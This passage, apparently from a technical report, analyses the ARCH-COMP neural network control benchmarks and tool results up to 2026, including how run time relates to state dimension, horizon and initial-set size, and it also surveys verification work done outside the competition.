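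The single pendulum resembles the first case. Its angle must be at most 1 radian after half a second. Immrax's developers simulated it under continuous feedback from the upper corner of the initial set, an angle of 1.175 radians and a speed of 0.2, and the angle was still above 1 radian after half a second. The pendulum meets the limit when the controller takes readings every 0.05 seconds.

The benchmark has almost no margin, since lowering the largest starting angle by 0.025 in 2024 made it provable. A small change in the timing of the commands can therefore reverse the result. immrax's "falsified" result is correct for its own model but is not a counterexample to the benchmark. Its four undisputed proofs also do not establish the benchmark's requirements, though other tools have proved all four with sample-and-hold.

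Continuous feedback should be a reasonable approximation when the controller acts often relative to how fast the plant changes. It would be much worse for TORA's first controller, which acts once a second, and immrax has no result for that controller. VerticalCAS has no continuous version to analyse, because its advisories come once a second by design.

### The contradictory result for attitude control

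In both the 2025 and 2026 reports, immrax's table marks attitude control as falsified, while the text describes a proof with the polytope method. The organisers treated the result as a violation, with Manzanas Lopez and colleagues writing in 2025 that immrax had found counterexamples on this benchmark.

The text about the tool itself is probably right. For the single pendulum, the developers describe the starting point of the violating run and plot the run. For attitude control, they describe no violation, and the method they name computes enclosures, which can prove safety but cannot find counterexamples.

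The benchmark's odd instruction to show that the specification "does not hold" may explain the mark. A team that followed it literally would record a successful safety proof as a failed specification. If that happened, the organisers' statement about counterexamples, probably based on the table, would be wrong for attitude control, and continuous feedback would have changed only one verdict.

### The 2027 edition

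As of early December 2026, the organisers had not published a benchmark list for the next neural network category. ARCH's call for the 2027 workshop, *14th Int. Workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, announces an online meeting on 2 June 2027 and a submission deadline of 1 April. ARCH invites new benchmark problems that are "not necessarily yet solvable" and asks proposers to explain how typical a problem is and what verification can show that simulation cannot.

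Sasaki and colleagues want harder benchmarks, with larger networks, richer plant dynamics or more challenging specifications. Manzanas Lopez made a similar proposal in 2024, to add plants that switch between modes of motion and plants whose own equations contain a neural network. Neither type appeared in 2025 or 2026.

ARCH-COMP has made more progress with unseen problems in its category for plants with linear or piecewise linear dynamics, where the organisers tried secret benchmarks in 2025 and 2026. They added the specifications just before the evaluation so that nobody could tune a tool for them. This relied on a standard format that the tools could read automatically. The neural network category still describes its requirements in a plain text file, which each team translates by hand. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a common format modelled on VNN-LIB, the format used for standalone networks,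 or a single file that also specifies the control period and the connection between network and plant.

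## Dimension, horizon and initial set size compared across the benchmarks

The suite has not changed since 2024, so one table can cover everything the tools attempted in 2026. Most numbers come from the definitions by Sasaki and colleagues, who give no network size for the pendulums, the airplane or CartPole. The last column counts only verdicts that sound tools reached for the full initial set.

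| Benchmark | States | Uncertain at the start (width) | Control period | Control steps | Hidden layers × neurons | Best sound verdict in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 4 (20 m, 1 m, 0.2 m/s twice) | 0.1 s | 50 | 5 × 20 | Verified |
| TORA, first controller | 4 | 4 (0.1 each) | 1 s | 20 | 3 × 100 | Verified |
| TORA, two further controllers | 4 | 4 (0.02 to 0.03) | 0.5 s | 10 | 3 × 20 | Both verified |
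| Unicycle | 4 | 4 (0.05 twice, 0.01 twice) | 0.2 s | 50 | 1 × 500 | Verified |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | 1 (4 ft) | 1 s | 10 | 9 networks of 5 × 20 | 3 verified, 5 falsified |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 (0.175 and 0.2) | 0.05 s | 20 | Not given | Verified |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | 4 (0.3 each) | 0.05 s and 0.02 s | 20 | Not given | 1 verified, 1 falsified |
| Airplane | 12 | 6 (1 each) | 0.1 s | 20 | Not given | Falsified |
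| Attitude control | 6 | 6 (0.01 each) | 0.1 s | 30 | 3 × 64 | Verified |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 6 (0.8 each) | 0.1 s | 50 | 3 × 64 | Verified |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 4 (36 m twice, 0.56 m/s twice) | 1 s | 40 | 2 × 256 | Unknown |
| Navigation, two controllers | 4 | 2 (0.2 each) | 0.2 s | 30 | 2 × 64 | Both verified |
| CartPole | 4 | 4 (0.2 twice, 0.1 twice) | 0.02 s | 500 | Not given | Unknown |

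### Dimension

Docking and CartPole, the two unsolved benchmarks, each have only four state variables. Tools have proved the requirements of two plants with six variables and one with twelve. In 2026 CORA needed 33 seconds for the twelve-variable quadrotor and 412 seconds for the four-variable navigation robot with its standard controller. CROWN-Reach took longest on the quadrotor, at 3,466 seconds, but it took about 3 seconds on each of the six-variable plants and between 3 and 135 seconds on those with four.

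The number of variables that start uncertain is more informative than the state dimension, because a tool has to cover a range of starting values only for those variables. This number never exceeds six, and the only twelve-state proof, for the quadrotor, covers a six-dimensional set of starting states. The competition results therefore provide no evidence either way about plants with seven or more variables uncertain at the start.

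### Horizon

Every instance that a sound tool has verified for its full initial set has at most 50 control steps. The horizon in seconds separates solved from unsolved benchmarks less well. TORA's first controller runs for 20 seconds and the unicycle for 10, and both have proofs. CartPole also runs for 10 seconds, but its network acts 500 times, and no sound tool has verified it for its full initial set.

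The figure of 50 steps depends on the benchmarks as much as on the tools. CartPole is the only benchmark with more than 50 steps, and it has 500, so the suite does not test whether a tool could handle 200 steps on a plant like the unicycle.

The number of steps does not explain every result either. CORA covered all 500 steps of CartPole for a reduced initial set. Docking is unsolved with 40 steps, though three of the solved benchmarks have more.

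### Initial set size

The widths in the table are hard to compare directly because the benchmarks differ in their units and in how nonlinear their plants are. The lead car's initial position in the cruise control benchmark is uncertain by 20 metres, but JuliaReach verifies the benchmark in half a second because the plant is almost linear and the cars start well apart. The attitude control ranges are only 0.01 wide, but the plant is more nonlinear.

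For benchmarks that end in a target region, a more useful measure is the width of the target divided by the width of the initial set. If this ratio is above 1, the set can grow and still fit in the target, but if it is below 1, the controller has to bring the states closer together and the tool's computed set has to shrink with them. The table shows the lowest ratio among each benchmark's variables and CROWN-Reach's times from 2026.

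| Benchmark | Initial width | Target width | Ratio | CROWN-Reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TORA, two further controllers | 0.02 | 0.3 | 15 | Verified in 6 and 7 s |
| Unicycle | 0.05 | 0.4 | 8 | Verified in 11 s |
| Navigation | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | Verified in 22 and 135 s |
| Quadrotor | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.15 | Verified in 3,466 s |
| CartPole | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Unknown |

CROWN-Reach's results, ordered from the quickest proof to the failure, match the order of the ratios exactly. This is suggestive, but there are only five benchmarks, and they also differ in other ways. CORA's results don't fit the pattern, since its proof for the standard navigation controller took 12 times as long as its quadrotor proof. The ratio also doesn't account for where the set ends up. The unicycle reaches its goal only at the last moment, so it has less room than a ratio of 8 suggests.

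### The arithmetic of splitting

Cutting each of n uncertain variables into k pieces gives kⁿ boxes to analyse.

The benefit of splitting depends on the source of the error. If the error is proportional to the square of the box's width, reducing it a hundredfold takes k = 10, which means 100 boxes for two uncertain variables, 10,000 for four and a million for six. If the error is proportional to the width, the same reduction takes k = 100, which means 10,000 boxes for two variables and a trillion for six.

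Developers avoid most of this computation by cutting some variables more finely than others. The last column below shows how many boxes each tool would need if it cut every uncertain variable as finely as the one it cuts most. The NNV splits come from Manzanas Lopez et al. (2025).

| Tool and instance | Pieces per uncertain variable | Boxes | Boxes with uniform cuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NNV, single pendulum | 35 × 40 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
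| CROWN-Reach, standard navigation controller | 40 × 16 | 640 | 1,600 |
| NNV, TORA ReLU-tanh controller | 4 × 8 × 6 × 4 | 768 | 4,096 |
| JuliaReach, TORA first controller | 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 | 240 | 625 |
| JuliaReach, unicycle | 3 × 1 × 7 × 1 | 21 | 2,401 |
| CROWN-Reach, quadrotor | 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 × 1 × 1 | 1,024 | 262,144 |

On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach leaves two of the six variables unsplit and splits a third in half. Splitting all six into eight pieces each would give 8⁶ = 262,144 boxes, 256 times the current 1,024. At the tool's present rate, the run would take about ten days instead of 58 minutes.

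The largest split in the table is for the smallest plant, the two-variable pendulum. NNV used 1,400 boxes for it and JuliaReach needed 12, while no splitting is reported for CORA or CROWN-Reach. The number of boxes therefore depends heavily on how much error a tool makes in each box.

NNV's boxes for the single pendulum are 0.005 wide in both variables. Boxes of that width would divide each of the double pendulum's four ranges into 60 pieces, or 13 million boxes in total. NNV took 0.07 seconds per box on the single pendulum in 2025. At that speed the double pendulum would take about 11 days, and each box would probably take longer because the plant is more complicated. This may partly explain why NNV has no proof for the double pendulum.

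A budget of 1,400 boxes allows 37 pieces per variable when two variables are uncertain, 6 when four are, and 3 when six are. With twelve, even two pieces per variable would exceed the budget, since that takes 2¹², or 4,096, boxes. Using 64 cores instead of one allows eight times as many pieces per variable when two are uncertain, but only twice as many when six are.

These figures assume a regular grid, which is the worst way to split. CORA's recursive splitting can leave most of the initial set in large pieces. The exponent also depends on how many variables need splitting, which can be fewer than the number that start uncertain. Attitude control has six uncertain variables, but no splitting of its initial set is reported for any of the 2026 tools, presumably because the ranges are so narrow.

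### The same quadrotor without a neural network

ARCH-COMP has another category for nonlinear plants, most of which have no neural network. *Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Nonlinear Dynamics* (Immler, Althoff et al., 2019) reports its results. One benchmark was a twelve-variable quadrotor with the same mass and moments of inertia as the one in the neural network category. Its positions and velocities also started between −0.4 and 0.4, and its other six variables at zero. A PD controller, which responds to the error and its rate of change, had to bring the altitude to within 0.02 metres of 1 metre in 5 seconds.

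All six tools handled this problem, taking 1.8 to 108 seconds on their developers' own machines. JuliaReach took 10 seconds. With the neural network controller, it has proved the requirement only for initial ranges a hundredth as wide, even though the target altitude band is three times as wide. Flow*, the library CROWN-Reach uses for the plant, was the fastest tool in 2019, but CROWN-Reach needs 1,024 boxes and 58 minutes for the version with the neural network controller.

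The comparison shows that twelve state variables and six uncertain ranges are not difficult in themselves. It does not isolate the effect of the neural network, because the PD controller also makes the problem much simpler. Its roll and pitch torques depend only on the roll and pitch angles and their rates, which all start at zero. If the desired roll and pitch are also zero, which the task suggests, the craft stays level and its altitude x3 follows

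x3″ = −(10(x3 − 1) + 3x3′)/1.4.

Under the PD controller, the altitude behaves as a damped spring with two variables. The horizontal positions and speeds are uncertain, but they don't affect the altitude. A neural network that reacts to all these variables couples them, so a tool has to track how they influence each other. The PD controller also acts continuously, so the tools did not have to handle a control period.

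Dimension matters even less when the plant is linear. The report on linear plants by Althoff et al. (2026) includes a clamped beam model with 200 to 2,000 state variables and no neural network. The neural network category has nothing near that size, so the state count alone cannot explain where its tools fail.

### A test that changes one factor

The nonlinear category also has an experiment of a kind that the neural network category lacks, in which the initial set changes size while the equations and horizon stay the same. Its Laub-Loomis benchmark, a model of enzyme activity with seven state variables, has a 20-unit horizon and three initial sets, in which each variable starts within 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 of a fixed value. The category's latest report, also titled *Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Nonlinear Dynamics* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026), gives these times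 in seconds.

| Distance from the centre | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 24 | 9.3 | 12 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 99 | 17 | 29 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 299 | 248 | 1,820 | 0.9 |

Making the set ten times as wide in every variable multiplied the run time by 12 for Ariadne, 27 for CORA and about 150 for DynIbex. JuliaReach's run time hardly changed. Its developers used a much looser error tolerance for the wider sets, which was still precise enough. For the widest set, CORA's developers switched to a different algorithm and DynIbex's developers split the set 64 times. Even these run times are not perfectly comparable, because the safety limit is also looser for the widest set.

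A single curve for how computation grows with the size of the initial set would therefore be wrong for most of the tools, even on one plant. Immler and colleagues added one of the three sizes in 2019 and judged that it helped locate the tools' limits more precisely. The neural network reports from 2024 to 2026 contain no comparable series. The closest equivalents are the reduced sets that developers chose when verification failed on the full set, such as the 40% of the CartPole initial set used for CORA, and each gives only one successful size.

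### From twelve benchmarks to general limits

A proof in the competition shows that some tool can verify that instance, while an "unknown" shows only that one tool did not verify it with one group of settings. Four further problems limit general conclusions about what closed-loop verification can handle.

**The networks are small**, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The largest with a stated size, in docking, has 512 neurons. The airplane controller has the most inputs, 12, and the VerticalCAS networks have the most outputs, 9. According to its developers, CROWN-Reach's network analysis can scale to very large networks, but the competition has never tested this in a closed loop. A controller that processes camera images would have thousands of inputs, and the record contains nothing similar. Sasaki and colleagues say that scalability problems arise even with the present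 networks.

Developers tune the tools. In 2026 JuliaReach's error tolerance ranged from 10⁻⁹ in its pendulum proofs to 0.5 on docking. CORA's developers describe their process as fully automatic for most benchmarks, but they tuned CORA's parameters for all of them. In 2024 Manzanas Lopez and colleagues acknowledged that many tools need manual tuning and proposed an "out of the box" comparison. The 2026 report does not include that comparison, so the record contains no results for untuned tools on unseen problems.

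Participants choose the benchmarks, and several came from teams that had already analysed them with their own tools, such as TORA from Sherlock's developers and the quadrotor from POLAR's. This favours problems that at least one method can solve. The original cart-pole benchmark, with its switching controller, appeared in only one edition, where the only proof covered a small part of the initial set. However, the organisers have kept docking since 2022 and CartPole since 2024, although no sound tool has solved either. The suite therefore includes hard problems too, but the share of benchmarks solved is weak evidence about neural network control systems in general.

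The twelve benchmarks differ in ten factors: the number of states, the number of uncertain variables, the widths of those variables' ranges, the control period, the number of steps, the network's size, its activation functions, the plant's nonlinearity, the type of requirement and the safety margin. These are too many to separate their effects on proofs with so few benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks can't be used to estimate the effects at all, because the airplane violates its requirement and VerticalCAS has no continuous motion to enclose. Of the remaining ten plants, eight have a full proof and two do not.

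CartPole, for example, has the most control steps, the shortest control period, the lowest ratio of target width to initial width, and an unstable plant. Any of these could explain most of its difficulty, and the data do not show which. Someone could fit a run-time formula closely to the twelve benchmarks by choosing which factors to include, but it would be of little use for predicting the run time of a thirteenth.

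### The organisers' replies

The organisers have answers to some of these criticisms. The first is that the competition presents a landscape of existing tools, not a ranking, on benchmarks chosen by compromise. This is a good answer to complaints that the comparison is unfair to a particular tool, and it also means the organisers don't present the suite as a representative sample. However, Sasaki and colleagues call the results a "comprehensive assessment of current tools", which is too strong for such small networks and so few plants.

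Their second answer is that the code is public. The benchmarks, each tool's settings and the submitted results are all online, and the tools run in containers. Outsiders can therefore check a verdict, see which parameters a team chose, and change the problem. They can't tell how many settings a team tried before finding ones that worked, but they can easily run the missing experiments. For example, a researcher could give the quadrotor's starting ranges several widths between ±0.004 and ±0.4 and find where JuliaReach stops succeeding, without writing a new tool or benchmark.

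Keeping the suite unchanged also makes results comparable from year to year. If the benchmarks had changed every year, nobody could have told whether JuliaReach's 2026 gains came from its rewritten libraries or from a change in difficulty.

The disadvantage of an unchanged suite is that teams have had three editions to tune their tools to the same problems. CORA's sevenfold speedup on the quadrotor in 2025 may come from such tuning, and results on the same benchmarks cannot show whether it would carry over to another plant. The organisers could keep the twelve benchmarks for comparison and add a few variants with different widths or control periods, which teams would see only after submitting their tools.

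## Larger systems and longer horizons verified outside the competition

No competition benchmark has more than twelve state variables or more than six that start uncertain, and no sound tool has proved a full requirement beyond 50 control steps. Work published elsewhere has exceeded each of these figures, including reachable sets for 200 state variables and proofs about small systems over unlimited time. Each of these problems was easier in some other way, such as weak coupling, a narrow initial set, a short run or a weaker guarantee. None of the results below combines a strongly coupled plant with an initial set as wide as the quadrotor's. The competition results therefore understate how many state variables tools can handle, but the hardest proofs among them compare well with the work outside.

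Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, analysed the largest system, a platoon of vehicles. Shen and Chou analysed a swarm of quadrotors, a robot arm and a plant that is itself a neural network. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe benchmarks that encode guarantees that hold for unlimited time.

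| System | State variables | Initial set | Horizon | Neural network | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platoon of 50 vehicles, nearly linear (Jafarpour and colleagues) | 200 | 100 variables, each 0.05 wide | 1.5 s | 2 layers of 100, steering the leader only | Subject to integration error |
| Six quadrotors, weakly coupled (Shen and Chou) | 72 | 36 variables, each 0.1 wide | 100 steps of 0.02 s | None stated | Sound for the given equations |
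| Ten-joint arm (Shen and Chou) | 40 | 10 joint speeds, each 0.2 rad/s wide | 100 steps of 0.01 s | None stated | Sound for the given equations |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (Shen and Chou) | 5 | 0.1 wide | One planned movement at a time | Plant model, 3 layers of 96 | Sound for the learned plant |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane (Kaulen and colleagues) | 6 | Regions around the target state | Unlimited | 275 parameters | Sound for the learned plant |
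| Nine control tasks (Kaulen and colleagues) | 2 to 6 | A region of the state space | Unlimited | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | Sound for the given model |

### A platoon of 50 vehicles

Each vehicle in the platoon has two position coordinates and two velocity components. Its acceleration follows the command, which a smooth function limits to 5 in each direction, so the plant is nearly linear. A network with two layers of 100 ReLU neurons steers the first vehicle. Every other vehicle follows the one in front using a simple rule based on their differences in position and velocity.

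Each vehicle affects only those behind it. The leader never reacts to the rest of the platoon, so the feedback loop that contains the network has four state variables however long the platoon is. Each extra vehicle adds four variables to the model but no new feedback through the network.

Like immrax, the method follows one trajectory of an embedding system, which describes a box around the states. A box around 200 variables takes 400 numbers to store. Jafarpour and colleagues report these run times, in seconds, for a fast version and a more precise one.

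| State variables | Fast version | Precise version | POLAR | JuliaReach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 14.2 | 12.6 |
| 36 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 80 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 316 | Failed |
| 200 | 2.4 | 46.4 | 4,256 | No result |

POLAR and JuliaReach had a slightly easier task, because their versions of the platoon left out small disturbances and the limit on acceleration.

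The two versions differ in how they combine the plant with the network. On the plant x⁺ = x + u with u = −0.5x from the start of this reference, the fast version loses the correlation between state and command, so the box grows. The precise version adds the two effects with their signs, so the box halves. This loss is easy to avoid when the plant is linear, but the linear plants in this literature are not always large. The linear test case of Jafarpour and colleagues has two state variables, five steps and a network with 15 hidden neurons.

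The initial set is also small, and the run is short. All velocities start at exact values, each position is uncertain by 0.05, and the run lasts 1.5 seconds.

The guarantee is weaker than those of CORA or CROWN-Reach because Jafarpour and colleagues compute the embedding system's trajectory with Euler's method and do not bound the error. Only the exact trajectory is guaranteed to enclose every state. For the plant x′ = −x and their step of 0.0125 seconds, Euler's method would put the upper bound at 0.221 after 1.5 seconds, while a state that starts at 1 ends at 0.223, so the computed box would be about 1% too small. Such an error seldom changes a verdict, but the result is not a strict proof.

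The same method did much worse on the competition's own problems. It verified cruise control in 0.4 seconds and TORA's ReLU-tanh controller in 5.6 seconds. It also verified docking from four initial sets, probably the small corner boxes that POLAR's developers had analysed in 2022. It failed on the remaining benchmarks because of long horizons and accumulated overapproximation. The failures included the four-variable unicycle, which CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR had all verified.

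### Six quadrotors and a ten-joint arm

Shen and Chou reached 72 state variables with DiffReach, a tool whose Taylor models keep only linear terms and, optionally, terms that multiply time by a state variable. A linear model of 72 variables and time has about 5,300 coefficients, and including all the quadratic terms would add about 194,000. Because the number of coefficients is fixed, a GPU can process the models efficiently. DiffReach took 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor and 0.20 seconds for six.

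The six quadrotors fly in different directions while spring-like forces pull each one towards the centre of the swarm. The computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as the sets reached in 100,000 simulated runs. Simulation can only underestimate the true sets, so the computed sets are on average at most 1.37 times as wide as the true ones.

This is a good result for a sound method, but the task is easier than the competition's quadrotor task because the springs couple the craft only weakly, the starting ranges are an eighth as wide, and the run lasts 2 seconds instead of 5. Shen and Chou do not state whether a neural network steers the swarm, and they measure the size of the sets but do not prove that the swarm meets a requirement.

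The arm has fewer variables than the swarm but gave looser results, probably because its joints affect each other strongly. Without splitting the initial set, the computed range for the arm's tip was 1.8 times as wide as the simulated range in one direction and 2.0 times in the other. Splitting the set into 512 boxes reduced these factors to 1.5 and 1.4 and took 0.4 seconds.

Shen and Chou put a neural controller with two layers of 64 neurons in the loop for a single quadrotor. Over horizons up to five times their base length, the computed set became infinite in 42% of the runs. Splitting the roll, pitch and yaw angles into eight boxes reduced this to 24%. At the longest horizon, the median volume of the finite sets was 18.6 times the simulated volume without splitting and 6.2 times with it. On the equations of a quadrotor, immrax returned infinite sets in up to 95% of runs over ten steps,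 which may explain why it has no quadrotor result in the competition.

### Guarantees without a time limit

A certificate is a function of the state that proves something about runs of any length, whereas a reachable set covers a run of fixed length. Two kinds of certificate are common.

- A Lyapunov function V is positive everywhere except at the target state, where it is zero, and it falls along every trajectory. The system therefore never leaves a region where V is below a fixed value.
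- A barrier certificate, the approach suggested earlier for docking, is a function that is nonnegative on all reachable states and negative on the unsafe set, as *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) defines it.

A small example shows why the proof need not depend on the horizon. Suppose that, for the earlier plant x⁺ = x + u, a tool has proved that the network's output is within 0.01 of −0.5x whenever x is between −1 and 1. The next state is then at most 0.5|x| + 0.01 in size, which is smaller than |x| whenever |x| exceeds 0.02. A state that starts between −1 and 1 therefore stays there and approaches the range from −0.02 to 0.02. Once inside that smaller range, it stays inside. One enclosure of the network proves this for any number of steps, and no error carries over from one step to the next.

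This is difficult because the condition must hold throughout the region, including at states the system would never reach from its initial set, and because someone must first find a suitable function.

Two VNN-COMP benchmarks test such certificates. In the first, cersyve, each network combines the plant, the controller and the certificate. The verifier must show that every certified state satisfies the safety constraint and that the system stays among the certified states. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the verifier on which CROWN-Reach builds, settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding violations in the other six. The benchmark supplies a pre-trained and a fine-tuned certificate for each task, so the violations probably come from the pre-trained ones.

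The second benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns a quadrotor with six state variables moving in a vertical plane. Each instance covers the states where a Lyapunov function lies within a given range. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 instances and found violations in the other 12. Its team had proposed the benchmark, and no other tool has a result on it. The ranges were random, so the 68 proofs together do not necessarily provide a guarantee for the whole region.

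A reachable set can also give a guarantee for all time if it returns to where it began. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025) show this for a two-variable oscillator in *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*. Every trajectory from a thin initial strip crosses the strip again after one cycle, so the set for one cycle covers all later ones. The computation took under 0.01 seconds. They claim the method scales well, but their only other example is a robot arm with four state variables, and neither example contains a neural network.

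Another approach shortens the forward analysis instead of removing the time limit. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward analysis with backward analysis, which computes the earlier states that lead to a given set. In principle, the forward set then only has to reach a region from which success is already certain. If each step makes the set 1% too wide, it ends up 12 times too wide after 250 steps, compared with 145 times after CartPole's full 500. The backward analysis has its own errors, and propagating sets backward through a network is hard. The strategy improved the performance of reachability analysis in its developers' tests.

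Some certificates rest on weaker evidence. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) uses a neural barrier function to keep a quadrotor away from obstacles. The barrier condition held at 99.1% of the individual states checked in hover and at least 99.9% of those checked elsewhere. None of the 576 runs ended in a collision, but the system also used a brake and a check on each command, both without proofs. Without the check, five runs ended in collisions, by at most 6.6 centimetres. The paper acknowledges that its results rest on these "uncertified devices". Even if the 576 safe starts were a random sample, they would only show, with 90% confidence, that fewer than 0.4% of starts lead to a collision.

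### Plants and cameras replaced by networks

Every competition plant has known equations. Contact between objects is hard to describe with equations, so Shen and Chou trained networks to predict how a T-shaped object moves when a robot pushes it. The five state variables give the object's position and orientation and the pusher's position.

One of the two trained plant models predicts the next state directly, so a network verifier can process a planned movement step by step without computing the motion between steps. The other has two layers of 64 neurons and predicts rates of change, so the tool must still enclose the motion over each control period. Its controller is the same size. Training with a penalty on large reachable sets made the sets much tighter and reduced accuracy only slightly.

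The guarantees hold for the learned model, but the real object may move differently. Shen and Chou suggest adding a margin for the model's error. This margin could be estimated with conformal prediction, a statistical method that bounds errors at a chosen confidence level, and the guarantee would then be probabilistic. They also ran the planner on a real robot arm at about ten plans a second, but describe that test as qualitative.

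LSNC-ReLU replaces its plant with a network for a different reason, to leave the verifier with only one kind of nonlinearity. The quadrotor's equations are known but contain sines and cosines, so a small ReLU network approximates them. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation, as VenMAS's proofs did in 2020.

Camera images pose another problem, because a tool would need a mathematical description of every image the camera could produce in a given state. One VNN-COMP benchmark, LinearizeNN, avoids this problem for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A second network generates the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two variables that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has 203,000 parameters but only four inputs.

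The verifier must show that the steering command stays within a margin of a linear function in each small region of these inputs. A closed-loop tool could then use the linear function and its margin in place of the image and the network. Kaulen and colleagues report that six of the seven tools settled all 60 instances, proving 59 and finding a violation in one.

This is one part of a closed-loop proof, because VNN-COMP does not model how the aircraft moves over time. The plant has only two state variables. Most importantly, the result covers only the images that the generator can produce, so the proof does not apply if a real camera records glare or rain that the generator never learned.

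### Why success with large networks does not carry over to the loop

The networks in VNN-COMP 2025 have up to 138 million parameters, about 2,000 times as many as the largest ARCH-COMP controller with a stated size, the docking controller, which has about 68,000. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances for the largest network, VGGNet16, proving 17 of them. Yet CROWN-Reach, which uses the same verifier, uses 1,024 boxes and takes 58 minutes for the quadrotor, whose controller has about 9,300 parameters.

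The number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty even for standalone networks. On two small vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, the best tool solved only 62.5% of the instances. Each VGGNet16 instance starts from one known image and allows small changes, in some cases to a single pixel. Many neurons therefore stay on or off for every allowed input, and the verifier can treat them exactly. In a control loop, the set of inputs grows and moves with the plant, so it cannot simply be chosen to be small.

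The two problems also tolerate different amounts of error. To prove that an image keeps its label, a verifier only has to show that the correct class scores highest. If the true margin is 4 points and loose bounds prove a margin of 1, the proof succeeds. In a loop, the looseness carries into the next step. An excess of 10% would rarely matter in a single evaluation, but 10% at each of 50 evaluations compounds to a factor of 117.

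Splitting also works less well in a loop. A standalone verifier can split a problem by whether a neuron is on or off and discard each half once it has proved the property there. In a loop, the tool still has to carry a half's states forward to the next step after proving them safe at the current one. If every part splits in two at each step, the tool has to follow about 10¹⁵ parts after 50 steps. Merging the parts avoids this growth but loses the precision gained by splitting.

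A tool could instead treat the whole run as one deep network. For the quadrotor, this network would have 150 hidden layers, with the plant's motion between each group of three. Shen and Chou compared the two approaches over ten steps, using a network with random weights and three layers of 96 neurons as the plant. Bounding all the steps jointly gave slightly tighter sets than bounding them one at a time but took about 100 times as long, although part of the time difference comes from their faster software.

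VNN-COMP provides stronger evidence than the closed-loop category in one respect. Its teams choose their settings before the organisers publish the final test instances, which limits tuning.

VNN-COMP also tests whether "verified" verdicts can be trusted. All 50 instances of its SoundnessBench benchmark contain a violation that is hard to find, so any proof points to a bug. NeuralSAT, the runner-up in the regular track, reported 12 of them as verified, and CORA reported 18. CORA's closed-loop proofs use polynomial zonotopes instead of the ordinary zonotopes it used in VNN-COMP, so this result does not cast direct doubt on them. But the closed-loop category has no benchmark with a planted violation, so agreement between independent tools is its main protection against such bugs.
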